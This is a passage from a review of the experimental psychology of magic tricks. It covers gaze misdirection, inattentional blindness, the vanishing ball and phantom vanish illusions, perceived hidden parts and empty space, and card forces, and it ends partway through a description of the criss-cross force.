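Kuhn looked at his right hand while his left hand dropped the cigarette, but he also moved his right hand and snapped its fingers, so we can't tell from the original trick which of these drew people's attention. In *You look where I look!*, Kuhn, Tatler and Cole (2009) isolated the effect of gaze. They used a trick in which the magician drops a lighter while his other arm makes a distracting movement. He looked towards the distracting movement in one version and towards the hand that dropped the lighter in the other. When he looked towards the distracting movement, viewers were significantly less likely to see the drop and spent less time looking at the hand that dropped the lighter.

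Viewers looked at the magician's face a great deal, particularly at his eyes when he was looking towards them. When he looked at an object, they usually looked at it too. In *Don't look now*, Tatler and Kuhn found that people watching a live trick followed the magician's gaze even when the researchers had told them beforehand that they would see a trick.

In the cups-and-balls experiment, the performer's gaze strongly affected how many people missed the secret move. Each group of 24 people saw a different version of the moment when the green ball went into the cup. One person missed the move when the performer kept looking at the middle of the table, nine missed it when he glanced sideways at an empty part of the table, and thirteen missed it when he looked up at the viewer. Thirteen also missed it when a small red ball appeared where the cup had been, and sixteen missed it when the red ball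 was combined with the sideways glance.

The version with eye contact best separates looking from noticing. Viewers met the performer's eyes only briefly, and they looked at the secret move for only slightly less time than in the version without misdirection, a difference that was not significant. Still, the number who missed the move rose from one to thirteen.

Where people looked did affect their chances of noticing the secret move, although it did not fully determine whether they noticed it. During the critical second, people who missed the move looked at that area for an average of 484 milliseconds, compared with 754 for those who identified it. Part of this gap exists because the figures pool all five versions, and the version that fooled almost nobody also gave people the least reason to look elsewhere. But in the three versions where the performer used his gaze as misdirection, the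 people he fooled also looked at his head for about twice as long as those he didn't fool.

### A coin that slides for half a second

Planning and making an eye movement takes upwards of 150 milliseconds, slightly longer than the cigarette's whole fall in the live trick. Barnhart and Goldinger thought this might explain why gaze had predicted so little, so they tested a slower secret action.

Barnhart, who is also a magician, placed a shiny half-dollar on a patterned mat, covered it with a napkin and put a second napkin on the other side. While he showed the camera the inside of a cup, a hidden string pulled the coin across the mat on a patch of matching cloth until it was under the second napkin. The coin was in plain view for about 550 milliseconds. The film stopped before he revealed the coin, and the researchers asked viewers where it was. Those who had missed the slide had no reason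 to suspect a trick and would name the first napkin, so this question avoids the problem of people working out the method afterwards.

Of 33 viewers who saw this film first, 18 missed the coin. Halfway through its slide, they were looking no further from the coin than the viewers who noticed it. But over the full half second, those who missed it directed 62% of their fixations at the cup and none at the gap between the napkins, while those who noticed it directed 35% at the cup and 13% at the gap. Barnhart and Goldinger concluded that eye movements do predict noticing when the secret action lasts long enough.

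They may be right, but half a second is also long enough for the eyes to follow something the viewer has already noticed, so the extra looks at the gap could be a result of seeing the coin. Where people were looking halfway through is a better guide to what helped them see it, and the two groups did not differ reliably at that point. A longer event does not always produce a difference in gaze either. Daniel Memmert found that people who missed the gorilla in the basketball film had looked at it about as much as people who noticed it.

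Another 34 viewers first watched three films in which the coin stayed where it was, and answered the same question after each. Only six missed the slide in the fourth film. Magicians who advise performing a move honestly before faking it would have predicted the opposite. Barnhart and Goldinger suggest that people learned they only had to remember where the coin was, which left them more attention for everything else, though the cup may also have become less interesting. The magicians' advice may still hold in a theatre, where the audience does not have to report the coin's position after every move.

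All the viewers then watched the sliding coin again, and the researchers encouraged those who had been wrong to find their mistake. Nine of the 67 still did not see it move.

### Microsaccades and blinks

Some researchers have looked for signs of covert attention in the eyes. Even during a fixation, the eyes make one or two tiny jumps a second, and several experiments suggest that these *microsaccades* tend to point towards whatever the person is covertly attending to. Todd Horowitz and colleagues disputed this in 2007, but most researchers now accept that there is some connection.

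Barnhart and colleagues measured microsaccades in 61 students watching the films of the sliding coin. The students had to keep track of the coin near the bottom of the screen while memorising coloured dots that appeared inside the cup near the top. Half of the students had to keep their eyes on the place where the dots appeared. When the coin began to move, their microsaccades became more vertical, with the average angle from the horizontal rising from 31 to 48 degrees. The angle also rose, from 31 to 41 degrees, at the same point in films where the coin stayed still, so expecting a movement was enough to produce some of the change.

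*Magic and cognition* goes too far in describing this as evidence about attention during magical misdirection. The researchers had told the students that the coin might move, and the students located it correctly 94% of the time. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few errors, they could not test whether microsaccades predict who will be fooled.

Blinks may also help hide the secret action. *Magic and cognition* describes an experiment in which people watching a trick tended to blink at the same moments. These shared blinks were more common around the magician's secret actions than around the impossible effects. A blink could hide a quick move. But people may blink when they think nothing important is happening, in which case their attention had already lapsed and the blink made little difference. People can also miss the action without blinking, since nobody blinked during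 Kuhn's cigarette drop.

### Missing a change to the thing one is watching

In the tricks so far, the secret action happened away from where most viewers were looking, but people can also miss a change at the point they are looking at. Tim Smith, Peter Lamont and John Henderson showed this in 2012 with a coin that a magician passed from hand to hand. Viewers had to guess whether it would land heads or tails. The coin changed to a different one while the magician's hand briefly covered it, and viewers did not notice, although they were looking at the coin and attending to it. They were attending to which side was up, which they could do without noticing what kind of coin it was.

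In Smith (2015), *The role of audience participation and task relevance on change detection*, 42 people played an online game in which they dragged playing cards onto piles with a mouse. In half of the rounds, one card changed colour as they dragged it. A seven of hearts, for example, might become a seven of spades. Nothing covered the card or interrupted the view. In another set of rounds, they watched what they thought was another player and checked that the player followed the rules. Smith had warned everyone that cards might change and asked them to report any change at once.

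Some people moved the cards from left to right, a task in which colour did not matter. They reported 47% of the changes while moving cards and 72% while watching. People who sorted the cards by colour did equally well whether sorting or watching, and reported about 75% of the changes while sorting. These results support magicians' long-standing advice to give a volunteer something to do, as long as the task does not involve the feature that the magician is going to change.

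The evidence is modest because only fourteen people did the left-to-right task and Smith had no eye tracker. A person dragging a card has to look at it for at least part of the way, but someone with a simple task may glance ahead to the next card. Smith accepts that this could explain some of the misses. Even so, people who expected changes missed more than half of them in cards they were moving themselves.

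### Whether people who report nothing saw nothing

Most of these experiments depend on what people say they noticed. A viewer who had a vague impression of something falling might still say they saw nothing, out of uncertainty or fear of looking foolish. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues examined this problem in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), using standard laboratory displays instead of tricks in five online experiments with about 25,000 people.

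In the first experiment, a cross appeared for a fifth of a second and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth round, a red line appeared with it, near the left or right edge of the display. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 107 of 374 people said no. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Sixty-eight of the 107 (64%) chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

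In three of the later experiments, the researchers also asked the same question of some people who were shown no extra object. This makes it possible to separate how well people detect an object from how willing they are to report one. The *hit rate* H is the proportion who say yes when there was an object, and the *false alarm rate* F is the proportion who say yes when there was none. A function z converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity (d′) is z(H) − z(F), and bias (c) is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell the two situations apart, and a positive c means they lean towards saying no.

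In the fifth experiment, H was 0.71 and F was 0.073. The corresponding values of z are about 0.55 and −1.45, so d′ is 2.0 and c is 0.45. People with the same sensitivity but no bias toward either answer would have reported the object about 84% of the time instead of 71%, but also reported an object that wasn't there about 16% of the time. Each person can be surprised only once, so Nartker and colleagues pooled everyone's answers as if they came from a single observer.

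The table gives the results for four of the experiments. Its third column shows how well people who had said "no" could then answer questions about the object.

| Unexpected object | Said they noticed nothing | Sensitivity of those people (d′) | Bias towards "no" (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line, 0.2 seconds | 29% | Side 0.51 | Not measured |
| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 28% | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
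| Black or white moving shape, 5 seconds | 57% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Orange or green moving shape, 5 seconds | 29% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 | 0.45 |

Every value in the third column is significantly above chance except the two for the side on which a moving shape appeared. The figure of 0.82 for colour is probably too high. People in that experiment were counting the bounces of black or white squares, and someone following the white squares might reason that they would have noticed a white shape, so the one they missed must have been black. Nartker and colleagues switched to orange and green to prevent this, and the figure fell to 0.12.

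In the remaining experiment, people also rated their confidence. The 204 who were highly confident they had noticed nothing still did better than chance at saying where the line had been (d′ = 0.34).

The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' objections with the paper. One reviewer of Nartker and colleagues thought the findings required only a small correction. In the first experiment, 39 of the people who said "no" then chose the wrong side, so they were presumably guessing. About as many must have guessed right by luck, so luck does not explain the other 29 of the 68 correct answers. If those 29 people did see the line, the proportion who missed it falls from 29% to 21%. The reviewer applied the same method to the other experiments and found that they had overestimated misses by about 1 to 8 percentage points.

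Nartker and colleagues replied that this assumes each person either saw the line or did not. They think awareness comes in degrees, so many people may have had a little information about the line, and some of them would still have chosen the wrong side. The results fit both descriptions, because a few people who saw the line well and many who saw it poorly would produce the same number of correct answers.

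The same reviewer doubted the result for highly confident people. Eighteen of the 204 were highly confident both that they had noticed nothing and about where the line had been, which looks like a misunderstanding of the scale. Fourteen of the eighteen chose the correct side, and the reviewer expected the effect to disappear without those fourteen. But removing only correct answers would push the result towards chance, so a fair check would leave out all eighteen. Nartker and colleagues argued that the two ratings were consistent, since a person can doubt that there was a line and still be sure which side it would have been on. They also pointed out that people who were highly confident they *had* seen something hardly ever gave contradictory ratings.

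Another reviewer objected that many earlier experiments, including the one with the gorilla, had asked a series of questions instead of just one. Nartker and colleagues replied that the additional questions were mostly yes-or-no too, so they carry the same bias, and that people may not want to take back their first answer. The reviewer also suggested that the correct guesses might reflect unconscious processing, as when a word flashed too briefly to see affects a later response. Nartker and colleagues accept that this is possible. They firmly claim that people who deny noticing an object retain some information about it, but only tentatively suggest that those people were partly aware of it.

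The firmer conclusion seems well supported, but the amount of information is small. In the experiment with orange and green shapes, an unbiased person who had said "no" would have used it to get the colour right about 52% of the time and the shape about 55%. A spectator who knew that little about a falling cigarette would have almost no chance of exposing the trick.

In an experiment by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock that Barnhart and Goldinger mention, people often made the opposite error, reporting an extra object when the researchers had not shown one. This makes Kuhn and Findlay's edited film more valuable, because it provided a check for false reports in a magic trick, as the displays without an object did for Nartker and colleagues. Nobody who watched the film claimed to have seen the lighter fall, so false sightings are unlikely to explain the successful reports for that trick.

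An indirect measure has also detected traces of a secret action that viewers did not report. *Magic and cognition* describes a study that compared viewers' reports about a trick with an implicit association test, which infers what people associate from how quickly they sort words or pictures. The test better predicted what they had registered about the critical event. The review takes this to mean that people can register an event without consciously noticing it. That fits the above-chance guesses, but viewers who only suspected the method might also respond faster to words or pictures connected with it.

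### What people believe about their own noticing

People who notice a secret action are often wrong about how they noticed it. *Magic and cognition* describes an experiment with four tricks that relied on inattentional blindness or change blindness. People who detected the method were more likely than those who missed it to believe they had looked at the critical spot. The eye tracker showed that most of them had seen it in peripheral vision, as twelve of Kuhn and Tatler's sixteen viewers did with the cigarette. Compared with those who missed the method, they also thought other people would be more likely to detect it.

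People who have not been tested are overconfident too. In 2000, Daniel Levin and colleagues described to students several changes that viewers in earlier experiments had rarely noticed, and asked the students whether they would have noticed them. Most said they would. In a second experiment, people also overestimated how often others would notice the changes, so they seem to have misjudged how much anyone sees, rather than just flattering themselves.

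A spectator who is sure they would have seen a cigarette fall seems to have a good reason to rule out the true explanation, which is that it fell.

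## Experiments on seeing things that are not there

Spectators sometimes report seeing an event that never happened. In the *vanishing ball illusion*, a magician tosses a ball up and catches it, usually twice, then only pretends to toss it again. Many people say they saw the ball rise and disappear in mid-air. Researchers have tried to find out whether these people see a ball or only conclude that the magician threw one.

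### The vanishing ball

Triplett reported an early test of the illusion in 1900. The performer sat behind a teacher's desk and threw a tennis ball about three feet into the air, then four or five feet. After catching it the second time, he dropped it between his legs and made the same throwing movement with empty hands. Of the schoolchildren watching, 47% said they saw the ball go up.

Kuhn and Land (2006), in *There's more to magic than meets the eye*, used a film in which Kuhn threw a ball twice, following it with his head and eyes. The third time he moved his hand and looked up in the same way, but kept the ball hidden in his palm. Of the 19 people who watched this version, 13 (68%) said they saw the ball move up the screen. They typically said it had left the top of the picture, where someone must have caught it. (The paper's summary gives 63%, a figure later researchers have repeated,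 but only 68% fits the detailed results.)

Most viewers also said they had watched the ball the whole time, but the eye tracker showed that they had not. On the real throws, they tended to glance at Kuhn's face before looking at the ball near the top of its flight. Twelve of the 19 looked above his head on each real throw, but only five did so on the pretended one. At least eight people therefore reported a rising ball without looking where it was supposed to have gone. People who saw the illusion looked no higher at that moment than people who did not.

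Kuhn and Land concluded that expectation shapes what people consciously see, but that their eye movements depend mainly on what is really there. This would fit a theory that the brain partly separates conscious vision from the control of movement.

The recordings show that people can report seeing the ball without looking for it. They are weaker evidence for two separate systems, because viewers may have had only a fleeting impression of the imagined ball and no time to look at it. On the real throws, viewers' eyes usually caught up with the ball where it slowed down and turned, but the imagined ball left the picture without slowing to a stop.

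### Gaze, earlier throws and sound

In a second version of the film, Kuhn looked at the hand holding the ball during the pretended throw, and only six of 19 viewers (32%) saw the ball rise. Kuhn and Land inferred that his upward look helped produce the illusion. Thomas and Didierjean (2015), in *No need for a social cue!*, suspected instead that looking at the hand had revealed the trick.

In the first test, the magician wore a black mask that hid his face. The illusion worked on 71% of viewers when he wore the mask and 68% when he did not. Viewers might have imagined the hidden face looking up, so in another film the magician stared at the camera throughout. This version fooled 87.5% of viewers, compared with 73% when he looked up, a difference that chance could explain. The illusion weakened only when the magician looked at his hand. It worked on 70% of viewers when he looked up, 42.5%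 when he watched his hand throughout, and 32.5% when he looked at it only during the pretended throw. The upward look seems unnecessary for the illusion, just as seeing Mac King's face was unnecessary for his coin toss.

Magicians commonly believe that the illusion needs a real throw first. Kuhn and Rensink (2016), in *The Vanishing Ball Illusion*, showed 50 students a film with either one real throw or none before the pretended one. The illusion worked on 64% of those who saw a real throw and 32% of those who did not. A real throw evidently helps a lot, but Triplett's idea that people see a residue of earlier throws can't be the main explanation, because the illusion also worked on students who had seen no real throw in the film but knew from experience what happens when someone tosses a ball.

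Among people who saw the illusion, the ball seemed to rise equally far in both groups. Kuhn and Rensink inferred that the earlier throw makes the illusion more common but not larger. But their measure could easily have missed a difference in size, because most of these people said the ball left the top of the picture, and they could not mark a point higher than that.

Sound also affects the illusion. In *The Vanishing Coin Illusion*, Begey, Didierjean and Thomas (2023) replaced the ball with a dollar coin because people expect a flipped coin to make a noise. The magician pretended to flip it once, with no real toss beforehand. In silence, 28% of viewers saw the coin rise, compared with 68% when a metallic clink accompanied the movement.

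A second experiment compared the clink with sounds that did not match a coin.

| Sound during the pretended toss | Viewers who saw the coin rise |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| A drop of water or an explosion | 72% |
| The clink of a coin | 85% |

A matching sound worked best, but most of the increase came from having any sound. Begey and colleagues suggest that a sound may take attention away from the picture, so viewers rely more on what they expect. Before they recognise a noise, viewers may also treat it as a sign that something has struck the coin. Triplett had found that the ball illusion worked better in dim light, which fits the idea that people rely on expectation when they can't see well. Bayesian models represent this as weighing prior expectations against sensory evidence.

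These percentages exclude people whose answers conflicted, about 16% of those tested in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Some, for example, marked the coin's last position above the magician's hand but said they had not seen it rise. For these people, whether they had seen the coin rise apparently had no simple answer.

### The phantom vanish

Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies (2016), in *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick*, went further and left out the object altogether. They showed 420 people five silent films online. In the first four, a magician used the same object, which was a silver coin, a red ball, a poker chip, a silk handkerchief or a crayon, depending on the viewer. Three of these films were magic tricks, and the other showed something odd but possible, such as the magician putting the coin between his teeth. In the fifth, he reached into a brass cup and mimed taking something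 out and making it vanish. His hand was empty throughout.

After each film, viewers described what had happened. The researchers did not ask about an object, so their questions could not have suggested one. Even so, 136 people (32%) described the last film as if it had contained an object. Ninety-one of them mentioned only "something" or "the object". The other 45 (11% of all viewers) named a particular thing. Thirty-nine named the object from the earlier films, and six named a coin.

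Viewers also rated how magical the last film was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 1 among those who reported no object, 9 among those who reported an unspecified one, and 33 among those who named one. The earlier film in which a real object vanished averaged 54 across all viewers.

Tompkins and colleagues conclude that expectations gave some people a vivid impression of an object that was not there. They see this as evidence against the psychologist James Gibson's claim that, optical illusions aside, healthy and sober people never see a non-existent object as if it existed.

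The 11% who named an object are better evidence for this than the full 32%. Someone who saw nothing in the hand but assumed it held something could naturally describe the mime as "He took something out of the cup." Even the viewers who named a silver coin may have inferred it, since they had just watched the same man take one from the same cup. The ratings don't show whether viewers saw a coin, because anyone who believed that one had vanished would find the film more magical either way. The experiment shows that people can sincerely report an object that was never there, but it doesn't refute Gibson's claim about seeing.

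### Seeing, inferring and misremembering

To find out what students had experienced when they watched a film of the vanishing ball trick, Kuhn and Rensink asked them whether the ball had gone up, where they last saw it, what happened in the film and how the trick might work. Each student's answers agreed closely. Of those who said they saw the ball rise, 96% thought the method involved the ball leaving the top of the picture, compared with 17% of the others. This consistency is good evidence that the students were sincere, but students who had only inferred that the magician threw the ball would have been just as consistent.

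The eye tracker measured the students' responses without relying on questions. Once the ball should have left the picture, 96% of the students who had not seen the illusion looked first at the hand that held the ball, typically within about a quarter of a second. Of those who had seen it, 42% looked first at that hand and 58% at the other, and this group took much longer to check the hand with the ball. Because the two groups differed before anyone questioned them, the students had not simply invented the rising ball in answer to the questions. But someone who merely believed that the ball had gone up would also have had no reason to check the hand.

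Perhaps people see the ball a little beyond its true position, and the illusion is an extreme case of this. When a moving object suddenly disappears, people tend to remember it as having travelled further than it did, an error known as *representational momentum*. To test whether this error explains the illusion, Thomas and Didierjean (2016), in *The ball vanishes in the air*, showed 42 students the trick. The students then watched clips of a real throw that stopped while the ball was rising. After each clip, they judged whether a ball in a photograph was at the height where they had last seen it.

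Nearly all the students made the expected error, but the 29 who had seen the ball vanish in the trick made it less than the others. The vanishing ball illusion is therefore probably not just a larger version of the same error. Kuhn and Rensink also doubted the connection, partly because autistic people show less representational momentum when judging facial expressions, yet were more likely to see the ball vanish in an earlier experiment.

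The place where the ball seemed to vanish also varied between experiments. Fourteen of the 29 students in Thomas and Didierjean's experiment said it disappeared while still on the screen, but Kuhn and Rensink's students mostly said it left through the top of the screen. The two films came from the same original recording. If people clearly saw an imaginary ball, they should have agreed more about where it went.

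Begey and colleagues suggest that the illusion could be a very brief false memory. A viewer expects the coin to rise, pictures it in the air for a moment, and then mistakes the picture for something they saw. To test this, they propose comparing the confidence and speed of people who saw the illusion with those of people who watched a real toss. This might show how convincing the imagined coin is, but a false memory could be just as convincing as a false perception.

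In Kuhn and Findlay's edited film of a vanishing lighter, some viewers guessed that the magician had dropped the lighter but none claimed to have seen it fall, so people don't automatically mistake a guess for something they saw. Viewers of the vanishing ball trick did claim to have seen the ball rise, so they probably weren't only guessing. They may have had a faint visual impression, or a false memory that formed almost at once, but experiments haven't yet shown which.

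### Seeing the hidden parts of objects

Seeing and inferring are easier to separate when the illusion stays in view, because people can study it for as long as they like instead of relying on memory. Amodal completion, the experience of an object's hidden parts, is such an illusion when those parts do not exist.

An illusion is *cognitively impenetrable* if it persists even when the viewer knows it is false. *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice—Unless it is Cognitively Impenetrable* (Ekroll, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two short horizontal cylinders whose ends meet behind an upright one. They look like a single long cylinder passing behind it, even to someone who has seen the two short pieces separately.

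*The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks* (Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll, 2020) includes a picture in which two fingers of normal length point towards each other behind a box and look like one extremely long finger. Viewers can't have reached this impression by sensible guesswork either, since anyone guessing from what they know about hands would say that there were two fingers.

Magicians use the same principle to multiply balls. One of the balls is really a hollow half shell with its round side towards the audience. A real ball fits inside it, so the magician can take out the ball and appear to turn one into two. The main point of *Against better knowledge* (2013), by Ekroll, Bilge Sayim and Johan Wagemans, is that the shell still looks like a complete ball to people who know what it is.

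In 2016, they and Ruth Van der Hallen reported that people still see a whole ball even when they put a finger inside the shell and can feel that it is hollow. The finger also feels shorter, as if to make room for the missing half of the ball. This is some of the best evidence that people perceive the hidden part instead of inferring it. If people were only guessing that the ball had a back, they could easily drop the guess once they felt the hollow, and the guess would hardly change how long a finger feels.

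In a 1922 textbook on visual illusions, Luckiesh argued that magicians use fewer such illusions than people suppose, and that spectators usually see correctly but judge wrongly. In contrast, Ekroll, Sayim and Wagemans argued in *The Other Side of Magic* (2017) that tricks with hidden things often need little skill because the spectator's perception produces most of the effect, and that even experienced magicians may not realise this.

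### Seeing hidden space as empty

Amodal completion works only when part of an object is visible. When an object is completely hidden, people often see the space that contains it as empty instead. This *illusion of absence* can hide a cyclist from a driver. In one of Svalebjørg and colleagues' films, a cigarette seems to vanish from the magician's hand but is behind his middle finger. The researchers think viewers fail to consider this because the space behind the finger looks empty.

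Øhrn, Svalebjørg and colleagues (2019), in *A Perceptual Illusion of Empty Space Can Create a Perceptual Illusion of Levitation*, found that the impression of empty space can make an object appear to float. If the space hiding a support looks empty, the object seems to have nothing beneath it. They argue that this impression is more than a lack of information, which answers a possible objection that people are under no illusion when they see nothing where nothing is visible. A person with no impression of the space either way would have no particular reason to see the object floating.

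One possible explanation is the *generic view principle*, according to which people tend not to see a scene in a way that depends on a coincidence of viewpoint. A finger hides a cigarette only from a narrow range of positions. It would be a coincidence for a viewer to be in one of them, so people see nothing behind the finger. The magician creates this coincidence by keeping the cigarette lined up behind the finger.

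This explanation predicts a stronger illusion behind narrow objects than wide ones. Øhrn and colleagues found a small difference of this kind. *Amodal Volume Completion and the Thin Building Illusion* (2018) adds an informal observation about a pillar that looked as flat and thin as cardboard. The space behind it also felt empty, but much less so in photographs. If other people have the same experience, tests that use pictures on a screen may underestimate the illusion.

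### What repetition and knowledge change

If an illusion persists even when people know better, it should also persist when the trick is repeated. Ekroll and colleagues tested this by showing 40 people films of eight tricks, three times each, and asking after every showing how the trick worked. Four tricks relied on amodal completion and four mainly on misdirecting attention. After three showings, no more than 19% of people had worked out any given completion trick, while at least 42% had worked out each of the others.

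The researchers also compared two tricks of each type that had been about equally hard at first, because the attention tricks might have been easier overall. Between 5% and 10% of people solved each trick after one showing. Later showings helped people much more with the two attention tricks. The statistical evidence for this difference was strong. Among people who had not yet solved a trick, the results of the second showing were about 55 times as probable if the two types differed as if they did not. The magician knew what the researchers expected and may have performed some tricks better than others, but this can't easily explain why repetition helped with some tricks and not others, because everyone saw the same film each time.

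Svalebjørg and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 75 people and added tricks based on the illusion of absence. There were nine tricks in all:

- In the completion tricks, a magician removed and restored the ends of a rope, pushed a pencil through a banknote and linked two metal rings. The rope, for example, was really two ropes, and one of the rings had a small gap.
- In the absence tricks, he hid a large coin, a cigarette or some playing cards in his hand.
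- In the attention and reasoning tricks, he dropped things into his lap in full view or pretended to pick up a coin while sliding it under a card.

Most people worked out the attention and reasoning tricks by the third showing, but very few worked out either of the other two types. Another 144 people started the survey without completing it, so those who finished may have been unusually keen on puzzles, but that would not explain the difference between the types.

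The participants also rated how magical each trick was. Their ratings fell after they solved an attention or reasoning trick, though not to zero, but did not fall at all after they solved one of the other tricks. This would be expected if the rope still looks like a single rope to someone who knows there are two. However, the result is tentative because so few people solved those other tricks. Svalebjørg and colleagues also suggest that discovering a simple method can feel magical in itself, because people can't believe they missed it, so "magical" may have meant something different to people who had solved the trick.

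The next table compares how repetition and knowledge affect these illusions. The entry on knowing that a cigarette will fall comes from an experiment in *Magic and cognition*, in which people who knew the method were better at detecting the drop. The entry on repeating the vanishing ball comes from unpublished tests mentioned by Kuhn and Rensink and by Thomas and Didierjean.

| Trick or illusion | When people see it again | When people know the method |
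|---|---|---|
| Cigarette dropped in full view | Most people see the drop | More people see the drop |
| Vanishing ball | The illusion weakens greatly or disappears | Unknown |
| Mac King's pretended coin toss | The illusion weakens but continues | Unknown |
| Partly hidden object | Few people work out the method | The hidden part still seems to be there |
| Completely hidden object | Few people work out the method | The space still seems empty, according to informal observations |

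The vanishing ball is hard to group with either the dropped cigarette or the half shell. As with the shell, people seem to see something that is not there, but they stop seeing it when the trick is repeated. Kuhn and Rensink suggest that the illusion depends on surprise. A viewer who has already seen the ball vanish no longer expects an ordinary throw, whereas the shell's round surface looks the same each time.

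A trick can resist repetition without relying on a perceptual illusion. When a magician drops a cigarette in full view, each showing gives people another chance to see it, but when he hides the gap in a metal ring, repeating the trick gives them no more evidence of the gap. A trick that depended on a secret accomplice would also survive repetition, but it would not be a visual illusion. Ekroll and colleagues suggest using resistance to repetition to look for illusions that psychologists have not yet recognised, which seems reasonable as long as other tests follow. The cylinders and the half shell are stronger evidence of cognitive impenetrability, because people still have the false impression when they know the truth.

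Knowing how a trick works corrects what people believe, even when it doesn't change what they see. Someone who has held the half shell does not think it is a ball, however much it looks like one. With the dropped cigarette, knowing the method also changes what people see, because they know where to direct their attention. Solid metal rings can't pass through each other, so people watching the linking rings could have suspected a gap without seeing one, but few did, even after three showings.

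## Experiments on choices that magicians control

Many card tricks begin with a spectator choosing a card, and they are impressive only if the choice seems free. Magicians often control the choice with a technique called a force.

In *Mind control trick*, Pailhès and Kuhn divide forces into two kinds. A *decision force* makes the spectator more likely to choose a particular item. It can fail, so the magician needs another way to finish the trick. An *outcome force* lets the spectator choose anything, but every choice leads to the same item. Researchers can test a decision force by measuring how much more often people choose the item than they would by chance. With an outcome force, everyone ends up with the item, so the useful measure is how many people realise that their choice made no difference.

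### Biasing the decision

In the placement force, a simple decision force, the magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks the spectator to push one forward. The third card from the spectator's left is the easiest to reach with the right hand, and people tend to avoid the ends of a row. Binet observed in 1894 that people offered three objects side by side usually take the middle one.

In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) tested the force on 100 people in a university cafeteria. Fifty-five took the third of the four cards, compared with the 25 expected by chance. In a second experiment, 100 people held a glue stick in their left hand so that they had to use their right, and 48 took the third card.

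People who took the third card felt as free as those who took another. They also had little idea how popular it was, guessing on average that 40% of people would make the same choice. Those who took one of the other cards guessed 38%, although only about 15% of people chose each of those cards.

A small change in wording weakened the force. In the second experiment, 60% of people took the third card when the experimenter asked them to "push a card", but only 36% did when she asked them to choose a card and then push it. People who took a different card typically said they had first thought of taking the third but changed their minds. This fits the observation by Camí and colleagues that magicians want spectators to answer before they have time to reflect.

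In the *riffle force*, the magician flips through the deck, showing one card for longer than the others, and the spectator silently picks a card they see. In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013), a professional magician tried this on 31 people in a shopping mall, and 14 (45%) chose the intended card. He then used the *classic force*, in which the magician spreads the cards so that the intended card reaches the spectator's fingers just as they take one. This worked on 17 of the 31. Chance would give about 2% in each case. People rated their freedom at about 8.6 out of 10 when a force had worked and 8.9 when it had failed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

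The researchers then showed films of riffled decks to 20 people in a laboratory. The viewers chose the longest-showing card 21% of the time, and they did feel somewhat less free when they chose it. Small differences among cards that showed for less than 120 milliseconds had no effect. Between 120 and 200 milliseconds, extra time made a card up to ten times as likely to be chosen but did not make people feel less free. Beyond 200 milliseconds the force became stronger, but people began to notice it.

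*Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015) reported much greater success with a live riffle force. Of 105 people, 98% chose the intended card, and 91% of those said they had chosen freely. But the riffle took about half a second, and the intended card was probably the only one people could see clearly, so in effect they had one card to choose from rather than 52. When Olson and colleagues imitated the force on a computer, showing 26 cards in quick succession, students chose the card shown longest 30% of the time.

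The *mental priming force*, devised by Derren Brown, relies on gestures. The magician asks someone to think of a card and pretends to transmit it to them. While describing an imaginary screen, she outlines a diamond with her hands. She also draws little threes in the air and points to three places where the symbols on the card would be.

Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, tested this force on 90 people, some live and some on film. Sixteen of them (18%) thought of the three of diamonds, when fewer than two would be expected to by chance. None of the 23 people who saw a film without the gestures thought of it. The force worked about equally well live and on film. Most of the effect seems to have come from the gestures for the number, since 39% of people chose a three, while 33% chose a diamond, which is not significantly more than the 25% expected by chance.

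The table compares these results.

| Decision force | Chose the intended card | Expected by chance | How free people felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement, first experiment | 55% | 25% | As free as people who took another card |
| Placement, second experiment | 48% | 25% | As free as people who took another card |
| Riffle, live (Shalom and colleagues) | 45% | 2% | As free as when the force failed |
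| Classic, live | 55% | 2% | As free as when the force failed |
| Riffle, on film | 21% | 2% | Somewhat less free |
| Riffle, live (Olson and colleagues) | 98% | 2% | 91% said the choice was free |
| Riffle, on a computer | 30% | 4% | 66% said their choices were free |
| Three of diamonds | 18% | 2% | As free as people who chose another card |

### The dispute over the three of diamonds

The priming experiment appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. The psychologist Geoff Cole criticised it there the following January in *Who's fooling whom in the science of magic?* (Cole, 2021), warning that magicians falsely present tricks as applied psychology, a problem discussed earlier. In *Reply to Cole*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2021) discussed whether magicians mislead science.

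Kuhn shares some of Cole's concern. In the Nautilus article *This Man Wants Magic to Be a Branch of Psychology*, he praises Brown as a magician but says Brown does "a massive disservice to psychology". Kuhn recalls that his supervisor left one of Brown's shows marvelling at the power of priming.

However, the experiment does not depend on Brown's honesty, because it measured what people chose after seeing the gestures. In another study, with 240 people, Pailhès and Kuhn again found that 15% chose the three of diamonds and 34% chose a three. Their weakest evidence is the comparison film. Even if one person in twenty would name the three of diamonds without the gestures, there is about a 30% chance that nobody in a group of 23 would name it. Earlier research suggests that people seldom name this card unprompted, which makes that explanation less likely. Many other priming results have failed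 to replicate, so a replication by researchers outside Kuhn's laboratory would be useful.

Even if the effect is real, it can't explain a performance in which the magician names the right card every time, because the force fails with more than four people in five. Pailhès and Kuhn say that magicians rarely use it and have a backup plan for when it fails. Cole could therefore be right that the most impressive tricks don't rely on priming, even if Pailhès and Kuhn are right that gestures can influence which card comes to mind.

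### Making the choice irrelevant

The criss-cross force is an outcome force. The magician starts with the intended card on top of the deck. The spectator lifts off any number of cards and puts them beside the rest. The magician lays the remaining cards crosswise on the spectator's packet, supposedly to mark the cut, and chats for a moment. She then picks up the upper packet and tells the spectator to take the card beneath it, which is the original top card wherever the spectator cut the deck.

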